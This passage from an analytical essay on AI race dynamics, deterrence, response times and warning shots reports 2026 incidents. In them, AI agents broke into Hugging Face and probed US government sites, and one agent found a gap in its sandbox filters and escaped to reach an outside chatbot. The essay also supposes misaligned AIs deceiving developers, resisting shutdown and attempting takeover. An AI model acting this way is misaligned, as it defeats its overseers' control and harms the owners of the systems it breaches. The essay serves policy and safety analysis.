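Neither model applies to a period when dangerous AIs already exist, because stopping research wouldn't make those AIs safe. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a danger that persists after both firms stop. Firms then respond to how fast the danger is growing rather than how large it is, so a severe but steady danger gives them no reason to stop. A higher level of danger can even prolong the race, because the firms have less future profit to protect. A long stalemate between misaligned AIs could put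 developers in that position. Another month of research would barely increase an already serious threat, and each developer might hope that the next model would protect it.

### Races between countries, and the case for several developers

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar argument about the United States and China, without a formal model. Its main premise is that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race would then leave less time for alignment research, draw people and money away from it, and make it harder for the two countries to work on it together. A race would also encourage secrecy, which would leave even less time because outsiders would discover the danger later.

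The paper adds that the least cautious project could determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 general AI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If that is right, a treaty between two governments might leave out the projects that most needed restraining.

One argument for racing is that the winner could then slow down. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the United States time to work on safety. According to the paper, this would work only if China accepted falling behind without attacking and the American government cared enough about safety to give up part of its lead. The paper also finds little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and American talk of a race could provoke China into competing.

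None of this shows that a single developer would be safer. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that one organisation would test its systems less thoroughly than many independent groups would, so an AI could deceive it more easily. The essay also argues that ruthless people would compete to control the organisation, that one accident or theft could cause a catastrophe, and that rival countries might attack a project that seemed about to take over the world. It accepts that having many developers spreads dangerous abilities and creates a continuing risk that one AI will attempt a takeover.

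Events in 2026 support the point about independent testing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found intrusions it had missed. If there had been only one developer, nobody else would have had such records to search. But this benefit comes from having several groups look for problems, which they could do without hurrying. Governments could in principle keep several developers and require them all to take the same precautions, so that none gained a lead by skipping those steps.

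### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

States might also prevent a race from reaching its end by threatening one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, they would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks, and go as far as bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try.

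If this arrangement worked, it would mainly delay dangerous systems. The main criticism is that states might not recognise a bid for dominance in time, or be able to stop it at an acceptable risk. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show how capable an AI is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It calls it hard to imagine that either would go to war over what looks like harmless research.

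The threat might come too late because a state may hesitate until the danger is obvious, and by then the rival's AI may be able to copy itself elsewhere. For example, a state might believe that its rival has a 2 percent chance of gaining dominance, and that sabotage would halve this chance but carry a 5 percent risk of war. Sabotage then makes sense only if the state considers domination more than five times as bad as war. If the state puts the rival's chance at 40 percent, sabotage makes sense as long as it considers domination more than a quarter as bad as war.

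The paper accepts that a state might take such a risk if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. But such threats work only on governments that value what an attack would destroy. A misaligned AI might care little about the country it runs in, and destroying its data centre could free a rival AI that the misaligned one had been holding back.

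### How long a response takes

Once people could see that AIs were dangerous, they would have several possible responses, which differ greatly in speed.

| Response | How long it takes | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a job | Seconds after an order | One job on a company's own computers |
| Pausing training to improve security | Days or weeks | One company's new models |
| Restricting chips | Months to write the rules, longer to close gaps | Mostly future computing power |
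| Agreements between states | Months for a simple one, often years | Whatever the parties can check |
| Defence by trusted AI | Weeks for one company, probably years for power grids | Systems whose owners take part |

OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some idea of the fastest responses. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that tests before its use had missed, and the company used those failures to design new tests.

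In August the company said it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. It used the time to strengthen the barriers around its research systems and to monitor more of its training runs. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Under the new rules, staff have 30 minutes to show that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

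These measures were tested on 20 September, when an agent working on an information search found a gap in the filters around its test environment and reached a public chatbot outside. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. That was a great improvement on the summer, when the company took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

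OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it reported that a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed would help a great deal against an AI that needed hours to break out, but only once someone had noticed the problem and decided to act. The system also can't stop a copy on a computer that OpenAI doesn't control.

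Chip restrictions would affect many developers at once, but slowly. The United States first limited sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and needed a year to close a loophole that let Nvidia sell modified versions. It has since loosened some of the limits. New restrictions would also do little about an AI that already had enough chips.

Governments can reach a narrow agreement fairly quickly after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about ten years from Ireland's first proposal to signature. An agreement to halt AI would probably take closer to ten years than eight months, because each side would have to check what the other was doing inside its data centres.

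In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on the dangers of AI, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The United States also announced a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents. It could prevent days of confusion if agents from one country broke into systems in the other. But it doesn't commit anyone to stop, and Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

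Trusted AI could speed up several of these responses. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Trusted models could find weaknesses and watch for intrusions much faster than people. But a company that had just discovered one of its models was misaligned would have to decide whether to trust the others, which it had probably trained in similar ways.

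In the invented example, governments might need two months to agree on what had happened and eight more to reach even a simple agreement on a response. If a race lengthened the window from six months to 12, they would have two months left to carry out the agreement. The original six-month window would have closed four months before they reached one.

### Whether people would heed a warning

More time helps only if people respond to what they see. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argued that governments probably wouldn't respond well enough. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments continued to fund research that makes viruses more dangerous. Soares thought only a few researchers wanted this work, and that if governments couldn't restrict it even after a pandemic, they were unlikely to restrict AI, which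 had far more money behind it and was less obviously dangerous.

He considered two reasons for hope. AI might need only modest help from governments, or people who understood the risk might be more senior by the time a warning came. He had some sympathy for the second, but doubted that good advisers would have much influence.

Commenters replied that he was relying too heavily on one case. Governments spent heavily to prevent computer failures at the start of 2000, before anything had gone wrong. The United States passed sweeping security laws within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It also agreed to help secure Soviet nuclear weapons less than four months after the failed 1991 coup in Moscow. Kokotajlo pointed out that a government can be good at one thing and bad at an easier one, and suggested that this might leave a 10 percent chance of a sensible response to AI.

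One commenter suggested that a response is more likely when there is a threat to the decision-makers themselves, a sudden and obvious harm, a convincing story, influential advisers and measures that are ready to use. The pandemic had some of these features, but many people disagreed about how it had started, and stopping research would not have ended it. An AI attack on a power grid might be easier to connect with a particular remedy.

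The strongest reply to Soares is that people can prepare some of these conditions beforehand. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the response to a warning could go either way, so plans and commitments made in advance could matter a lot and would be harder to abandon under panic or commercial pressure. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives a personal example. Its author had already thought about what different AI abilities would mean, and changed their mind as soon as they saw a computer hold a conversation, whereas someone unprepared might have seen only an amusing program.

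This reply implies that the time before danger becomes visible is more valuable, because people would prepare then. That weakens the case for giving up nine early months to gain six later ones. If preparation cut the response time from ten months to five, even the careful developer's six-month window would be long enough to respond.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI paused twice before any law required it to, and its monitoring caught the September escape quickly. In 2022 a commenter cited a prediction market that gave only a 7 percent chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. By September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, according to Condon. The companies' response doesn't refute Soares, who had more hope for companies than for governments, and the American government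 mainly responded by talking.

The pauses were also short. One commenter in 2022 hoped that a warning would make companies slow down for a couple of years. OpenAI stopped for two weeks, and then for 11 days. Many of its projects took longer to restart, but that is still closer to fixing a problem than to changing its plans. A company could respond well to every warning with pauses like these and still reach dangerous systems only a few months later than planned.

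### Stopping several rivals at once

A pause at one company doesn't stop its competitors. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, Anthropic too had reportedly suspended some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Both companies had signed a letter on pacing advanced AI development, but neither had stopped it altogether.

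Anthropic may have been right to continue in August. Safeguards that fail at one company can work at another, and stopping everyone after every incident would be very expensive. If rival AIs were holding each other back, stopping only one could be worse than stopping neither.

Two misaligned AIs might each have a 10 percent chance of taking over within a year while the other is running, and a 30 percent chance if running alone. If people leave both running, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 percent, assuming their attempts are independent. If people stop one and can't stop the other, the chance rises to 30 percent. Stopping one first therefore lowers the risk only if people have more than about a 37 percent chance of then stopping the second before it can act.

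People would do better to stop both AIs at the same moment, but that is much harder. If four companies each had an independent 80 percent chance of halting their AI in time, the chance that all four would succeed is only about 41 percent. One company's methods also don't transfer easily to another company's AI. OpenAI's monitoring includes programs that inspect a model's internal activity at every step. These programs require access to the model itself, so OpenAI couldn't use them on Anthropic's AI without Anthropic's help.

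Cutting off electricity or internet access across a region could stop several AIs at once, whoever built them. It would also shut down much of what people depend on and give every AI the same reason to resist. A narrower shutdown order, sent secretly to every major data centre, would avoid some of this harm, but companies and governments would need to have agreed on it and tested it before the emergency.

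Each company would also have a reason to leave its own AI running. If models do most of the security work by then, a company that switched off its AI would lose much of its defence against the others. It might ask for a short exemption until its rivals had stopped theirs, and they could ask for the same.
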